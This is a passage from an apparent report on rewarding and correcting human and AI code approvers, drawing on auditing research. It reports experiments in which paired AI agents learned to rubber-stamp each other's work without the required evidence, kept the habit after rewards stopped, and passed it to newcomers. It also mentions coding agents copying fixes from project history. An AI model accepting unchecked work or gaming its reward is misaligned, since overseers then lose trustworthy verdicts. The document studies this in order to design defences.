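The deadline matters because delays seem to be common. The AFM noticed that a poor assessment of an audit sometimes took a long time to affect the auditor's variable pay. Sending the money to testing follows the Dutch rule and keeps other approvers from profiting when someone blames a colleague. Rule 10D-1, as reproduced in PwC's library, has another useful safeguard: it forbids companies to compensate executives for what they have lost. A manager would likewise defeat this scheme by quietly making up an approver's loss with a discretionary bonus.

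Once people know that a change broke the payment system, they easily convince themselves that the fault was obvious. Reviewers hearing an appeal should therefore see the change among similar ones that caused no trouble, with only the evidence that existed on the day each was approved, and without being told which one failed.

One reviewer is not enough for this, because METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the fixes that their own projects had merged. If three reviewers each independently rejected acceptable work at that rate, all three would reject the same acceptable change about 3% of the time, so a unanimous rejection is fairly convincing.

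### How approvers may protect the balance

Approvers can most easily avoid losing money by rejecting more changes. Under the decision rule, an approver that earns nothing for approvals and loses points only for escapes will reject anything slightly suspicious. Deducting 1 point for each false rejection and 24 for each traced escape brings its threshold back to 10% with a 12-month window. People tend to dislike large, uncertain losses, so human approvers may be more cautious than this arithmetic implies. A team should suspect over-caution if rejections rise while the number of confirmed gaming changes stays the same.

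An approver may also leave before the escapes surface. Rule 10D-1 covers former executives, and a team can likewise hold the balance until the window closes, even if the approver has left. This is essential if approvers change teams every six months, as suggested earlier, because a 12-month window always outlasts their term.

Research on auditors who are about to move on is mixed. In an experiment by Winn, experienced auditors put in less effort in the year before they had to rotate off a client, but a high risk of inspection offset the drop. An unfinished study of Dutch partners close to compulsory retirement suggests the opposite. Bosman told Quadackers (2026), in *Tjibbe Bosman wil dat accountants durven te twijfelen*, that these partners seem to become stricter with clients because they expect a successor to take over. Both results suggest that someone should review a departing approver's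 recent work. The successor could backcheck a sample of it, and the team could tell the approver about the check in advance.

Hidden escapes are a more serious problem, because the approver is often best placed to notice an old mistake. Suppose an approver realises, six months into a 12-month window, that it carelessly let a gaming change through and nobody has noticed. The chance that someone will find and trace the escape in the remaining six months is 0.25. If the approver would then lose 27 points, staying silent loses it about 7 points on average, so it has a financial reason to report the mistake only if it would lose less by reporting.

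If an approver is the first to report an escape, the team could deduct only the original point. Approvers would then gain by staying silent only in roughly the last three weeks of the window. The discount shouldn't apply to an approver who knew about the gaming when approving the change. The team also has to reward other people for reporting escapes, or at least make sure they don't suffer for it. Pyzoha's executives show what can happen when a correction needs the agreement of the people who would lose money by it.

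The last approver in a chain tends to get the blame. But an engineer who signs off a change after a model has reviewed it may reasonably have relied on the model's report. A manager may also have pushed for the release, as happened at Boeing. The Dutch scheme takes everyone's role into account for this reason.

Splitting one loss between several approvers is a poor solution, however. If three share the 27 points equally, each expects to lose only 3.3 points for an escape, and each approver's threshold rises from 10% to 30%. Each should instead face the full loss, but only for checks it skipped itself. The manager needs something at stake too. Britain's new bonus rules encourage banks to make senior managers' pay reflect failures of risk management in their areas, and a software company could do the same for a manager who pressed for a bad approval.

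### Holding a model to past approvals

A model has no balance to lose, so a company has to use what it learns from an escape in other ways, all of which depend on a good record of each approval. The record should contain the exact version of the change, the task, the test results, the files the model opened, the commands it ran and its verdict. It should also include the model's version, its instructions, any stored notes it could read and the name of the person who allowed it to approve that kind of change. The company should keep these records for longer than the window, in a system that neither the proposer nor the approver can edit.

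The company can use hindsight feedback to train the approver on an old approval once it knows how the change turned out. The trainer gives the model the same task, change and evidence again and scores its new verdict against the known outcome. The trainer first has to remove any record of what happened after the original approval, including later commits and bug reports. Otherwise, the model may learn to look for the eventual fix, much as coding agents have copied solutions from a project's history.

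Waiting for outcomes makes the labels more accurate but never complete. Suppose the original approver accepted all 1,000 changes in a month, including 50 gaming ones, and 25 of those 50 have been discovered after six months. If the trainer treats every other approval as correct, it also rewards the model for accepting the 25 that remain undetected.

A larger penalty can correct for this. Let s be the share of escapes that have surfaced. Accepting a change earns +1 if nobody has found a fault and −x if the change is a known escape, and rejecting it earns 0. For a change that has probability q of being gaming, the expected reward for accepting is

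(1 − qs) − qsx.

For the model to reject at q = 0.10, x has to be 10/s − 1, which would be 9 if every escape had surfaced. At the discovery rate used earlier, x is about 12 after a year, 19 after six months and 33 after three months. Getting feedback sooner therefore means putting more weight on fewer examples, which makes training noisier.

The escapes already found often differ from the ones still hidden, though the formula assumes they are alike. A crash on the home page surfaces within hours, while a missing security check may go unnoticed for years, so the model would learn to catch the faults that users notice quickly anyway. Random backchecks are the best remedy because they cover all accepted changes and produce results within days.

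Nobody uses rejected changes, so nobody learns whether they would have worked. Training a model only on the outcomes of past approvals therefore won't correct its predecessor's false rejections. The team should test a random sample of rejected changes and add the results to the training set.

### Reducing a model's authority after escapes

The company can limit what a model may approve alone while it retrains the model, or if the model is closed and the company can't retrain it. After the model misses several defects in payment code, it could keep its authority over documentation while an engineer approves every payment change. This prevents the same weakness from causing more harm, but it doesn't deter a model the way a pay cut might deter a person, unless the model's training has made it respond to such limits.

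The trigger should allow for chance variation in how many gaming changes surface. In the running example, an approver that catches 60% of gaming lets in 20 gaming changes a month, of which an average of 10 surface within six months. If the team acts when 18 or more surface, it will wrongly restrict a normal approver for about one of every 70 months of its work. For an approver that has stopped reading, an average of 25 surface, and the team will detect it about 94% of the time.

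By then, that approver has been accepting everything for at least six months and has let in about 300 gaming changes. Backchecks of one in five accepted changes would find about nine escapes in the first month, compared with three or four for the normal approver. Delayed outcomes are therefore better for deciding how much an approver should be paid than for detecting a problem early.

An escape may surface after the company has replaced the model that approved the change. Penalising the retired version is pointless, but the company can use the record to test whether the current version would also approve the change. If it would, the company should restrict it in the same way. The company shouldn't restore full authority automatically when the version changes, because the developer may have trained both versions with much the same data and rewards.

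The financial loss should fall on whoever decided what the model could approve without further review. In the running example, this is the team lead, who chose the model and would also gain from faster merges. If the company has followed the earlier advice and given that choice to someone outside the proposing team, that person should have the deferred bonus, and their budget should pay for repairing the escapes. They should also bear some of the cost of false rejections, or they will choose a model that rejects too much.

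The engineer on duty should lose pay only for skipping a check that was part of their job. If the company bought the model, it can ask the developer, under their contract, to share the cost of escapes. This will probably be hard to enforce unless the company's records show which version of the model approved the change and what evidence that version had.

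## Correcting an approver that has learned to accept without checking

An approver may still accept whatever passes even after a team has fully fixed its rewards. It learned to do this under the old reward and may have no reason to stop. Cahyono tested several ways to end this habit in pairs of AI agents that judge each other's work, using a shorter version of the game devised by Shi, Zhang and Yang.

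### Trying to end the habit

In each episode, both agents checked whether a Python function met its specification, then exchanged two rounds of short messages. As in the original game, the messages were always too short to hold the complete log that the rule required, and accepting usually earned a reward.

Cahyono counted the habit as formed once both agents had accepted in the same episode twice. He saved each pair's history at that point, collecting 15 from each of three models. He then resumed each history many times, changing one factor each time, to compare each pair with itself. The study comprises 1,325 runs. The table shows how often both agents accepted without the log in the four or five episodes after the saved point.

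| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the reward continued | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stopped, private notes removed | 66% | 100% | 90% |
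| Reward stopped, reasons for verdicts removed | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, past messages removed | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stopped, all memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stopping the reward made almost no difference to two of the models, even when every episode began with a notice that it had stopped. One DeepSeek agent wrote, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." GPT-6-Luna's rate fell after the notice, but in only 8 of its 15 histories, which could be chance. The reward seems necessary to start the habit, as the unrewarded pairs described earlier suggest, but not to keep it going.

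The unexplained penalty had no significant effect, perhaps because it was too small. When the partner's work was correct, the penalty only cancelled the 10 points for an accurate verdict, so accepting and rejecting earned the same score. Adding a message that named the broken rule lowered the rate in all 15 of GPT-6-Luna's histories but had much less effect on the other models.

Cahyono also cut each history just before the first mutual acceptance, when most of the agents' past verdicts were rejections, and changed the rule to allow summaries. The agents accepted in 88 of 90 first verdicts, so they weren't simply repeating what they had done before. They stopped rejecting as soon as the rule allowed it, but they didn't go back to rejecting when the reward ended. He concludes that they had come to believe a summary was enough evidence.

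In a smaller test of GPT-6-Luna, that belief didn't lead to wider dishonesty. Agents with the habit never lied to an auditor to protect their partner, and when the partner admitted its work might be wrong, they accepted it in only 2 of 27 cases. This is only mildly reassuring for software, because an approver that has come to believe a pass signal is enough may be honest in every other way and still accept every change that games the signal.

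These results come from one preprint by a single author, who used smaller models and mostly followed them for five episodes or fewer. He also selected pairs that had formed the habit within ten episodes, so the results may overstate how persistent the habit is. The percentages probably depend on the task too. When GPT-6-Luna searched databases instead of checking code, telling it that the reward had ended reduced mutual acceptance to 1 of 25 episodes.

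Most importantly, a code approver could have read the change all along, unlike these agents. It may have learned to accept without checking more to save effort than because of a belief about evidence, and no experiment has shown whether a habit like that lasts as long as theirs.

### Replacing one agent

Cahyono replaced one agent in each pair by wiping its memory. With the reward stopped, the wiped agent never accepted without the log, while its partner still did so in 73% of verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini.

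While the reward stayed in place, the newcomer often learned to accept without checking too. Within five episodes, the habit had formed in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, it formed in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15. Using a different model for the newcomer didn't prevent this. The habit formed in 69 of 90 mixed-model pairs with one experienced agent, compared with 38 of 90 in which both were new.

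DeepSeek pairs formed the habit again in all 15 runs even after both agents lost their memory, because the reward was still there. A team that replaces its approver before removing the shared reward may therefore see the problem return within days.

### Inspectors who change workplace

People seem to carry habits of approval with them too. In *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, Pierce and Snyder (2008) studied vehicle emissions tests in a northern American state. Some stations passed far more cars than others, even after adjusting for the cars' age, model and mileage. The highest pass rates probably reflect fraud. An inspector can pass a dirty car by testing a cleaner one in its place.

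The study followed 1,104 inspectors who worked at more than one station. When inspectors moved to a station with a pass rate 10 percentage points higher, their own rate rose by a little under 2 points. The rise came almost at once, with no clear sign of further change. The inspectors seem to have kept most of their own leniency or strictness. Those who had done the most tests changed least, by about 1 point.

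The inspectors weren't assigned to stations at random, so like-minded people may have ended up working together. Pierce and Snyder also can't separate the effects of pay, company rules and colleagues. But the small shift contrasts with Gujarat, where the same audit firms reported very differently once their terms changed. An inspector's new station probably had much the same reasons to please its customers as the old one. Moving a lenient approver to another team is unlikely to help much if the new team has the same reward.

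### An order for the repair

These results suggest the following order:

1. Make the required evidence available.
2. Remove the shared reward.
3. Clear the approver's memory, or replace the approver.
4. Where two agents review each other's work, do this for both.
5. Recheck past approvals.
6. Test the approver again.

If the approver is a model, the team should first save a copy of it, including its memory. The team can then try each repair on copies, as Cahyono did, which requires little more than computing time. Until the repair is finished, another approver should handle the riskiest code.

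Evidence comes first because it had the quickest effect in the experiment. Once Cahyono made complete logs available, agents with the habit rejected almost all faulty work. With their memory intact, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek each accepted it in 0 of 45 cases, and Gemini accepted it in 2 of 45. Even 0 in 45 is compatible with a true acceptance rate of about 8%. The settings published with the study also suggest that a script delivered the log, so the agents may not have had to ask for it. The agents tested by Luo and colleagues seldom insisted on such evidence.

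The merge system should therefore show the approver the task, the full change and the log of how the proposer made it, and let the approver run the code. This takes engineering time to build and approval time to use. In the running example, full inspection takes 100 hours a month. If the company pays for only 60, a rule to inspect everything is as impossible to follow as the one in the game, and approvers will learn to ignore it. It would be better to require full inspection of the 600 riskiest changes and openly merge the rest based on their test results.

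Evidence was enough to correct the approver in a game that rewarded accuracy, but it won't be enough under a shared pass rate, which rewards the approver for accepting even faults it can see. Removing that reward is likely to slow merging, and the team will have to fund backchecks or another incentive for the approver to inspect.

### Clearing a model's memory

Clearing part of a model's memory may leave the habit in place. Cahyono removed the past messages, the private notes or the reasons for verdicts from each of the three models, and the habit survived in eight of the nine combinations. A code approver's memory may also include old review threads, summaries of earlier sessions and instruction files that it has edited. All of these need clearing, including any copies that a new approver would read.

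The model then loses what it had learned about the code. Luo and colleagues point out that restricting an agent's history removes the memory that makes it useful over long periods. Until the model relearns the code, it may wrongly reject genuine changes more often, as an approver from outside the team might.

A team could delete every past verdict and the reasons for it from the approver's memory and keep only plain facts about the code, though nobody has tested this on code approval. It could also let old memories expire. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that remembered only their last five episodes gave up the habit as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. From the fifth episode on, they accepted in none of 60 verdicts. Expiry avoids a sudden loss of knowledge, but the approver keeps letting in bad changes while the habit fades.

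Clearing both agents matters mainly where they approve each other's work. A proposer that only writes code has no verdicts to correct, and newcomers in the experiment didn't pick up the habit from their partner once the reward had stopped. But if a second model or an engineer also approves changes, the team should test that approver before keeping it. Replacing both loses twice as much knowledge and leaves nobody who remembers why earlier changes were made.

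### Replacing a human approver

Nobody can clear a human approver's memory, so the options are to retrain or replace the person. Studies of mandatory auditor rotation give mixed evidence on replacement.

Auditors in Europe have to name the most significant matters in an audit. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?* (Federsel, 2024) compared these lists across 6,103 annual reports from 29 countries. The topics changed considerably when a company switched audit firms, but only slightly when the same firm assigned a new partner. Different topics don't necessarily mean a better audit. Still, a team that replaces an approver but keeps the same checklist and colleagues may get similar reviews.

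American evidence is also discouraging. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that new partners looked at the audit afresh. Audit hours rose after a rotation, and replacing several team members at once seemed more disruptive. Firms often had the new partner shadow the old one beforehand. This makes the handover easier, but an approver who accepts without checking could pass that habit on to the successor they train.

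Cutting ties completely doesn't guarantee an improvement either. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its clients had to find new auditors, and some followed their Andersen auditors to a new firm. *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change*, by Blouin, Grein and Rountree, found no significant improvement among clients that cut ties with Andersen and whose accounts had relied on unusually large accounting estimates.

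Results from China are more favourable. CUHK Business School's *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* describes a study by Lennox, Wu and Zhang of 6,341 annual audits. In their last year before rotation, partners were more likely to make a company correct its profits, as were their successors in their first year. The outgoing partners may have expected their successors to find anything they left uncorrected.

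A visible failure may also change how people work. BYU Marriott School of Business' *20 Years Later, Accountants Burned by Enron Scandal Outperform Peers* (2022) reports that 0.8% of the clients of former Andersen employees later had to correct their accounts, compared with 2.3% of their peers' clients. These employees had all become partners at the four largest firms, so they may already have been unusually good auditors. The researchers suggest simulating audit failures in training. A software team could do the same by showing approvers a faulty change they had accepted and having them find the fault. This takes an hour or two and keeps someone who knows the code, so it is worth trying before replacing an approver who is no longer rewarded for the pass rate.

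### Finding what got through

Correcting an approver does nothing about the changes it has already accepted, and AI agents may go on copying tricks from them.

*U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) reports that the frequency of misstatements didn't change after a new partner took over, but companies discovered and announced more past errors. PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025) reports that 29% of companies with serious corrections had changed auditors in the previous year, compared with a normal rate of 11%. Some of these companies may have changed auditors because they were already in trouble. Even so, the two findings suggest that a new approver should review old work as well as new changes.

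Suppose the approver in the running example stopped reading three months ago. It has since accepted 3,000 changes, about 150 of them gaming. Rechecking them all at 20 minutes each would take 1,000 hours. The team can first use the approver's logs to find when it stopped opening files, then recheck the riskiest tenth of the changes since that date. This takes 100 hours and would expose 13 or 14 gaming changes if gaming is spread evenly across the changes and each recheck finds 90% of it. Rechecking a random sample of another 150 takes 50 hours and gives a rough estimate of how many gaming changes remain. The team can then use software to look for the same tricks elsewhere.

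### Testing the repaired approver

The approver then needs the two-step test described earlier, with new planted changes. The test should include cases with missing evidence, such as a log that fails to load, because an approver may reject faults it is shown and still accept work it can't check. A human approver needs 36 hours to judge 60 planted changes and 300 genuine ones at six minutes each. A model can judge copies of the same changes for the price of the computing time.

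The team should test the approver right after the repair and again after a month of normal work, because at the first test its memory is nearly empty and any remaining reward has had no time to affect it. If the approver does well at first but later becomes lenient, the team has probably missed a reward and should look again for anything that rewards the approver when a change passes. If a model fails the first test even with its memory cleared and full evidence provided, the habit is probably in its weights, and the team has to retrain it with a method such as PROVE or use a different model.
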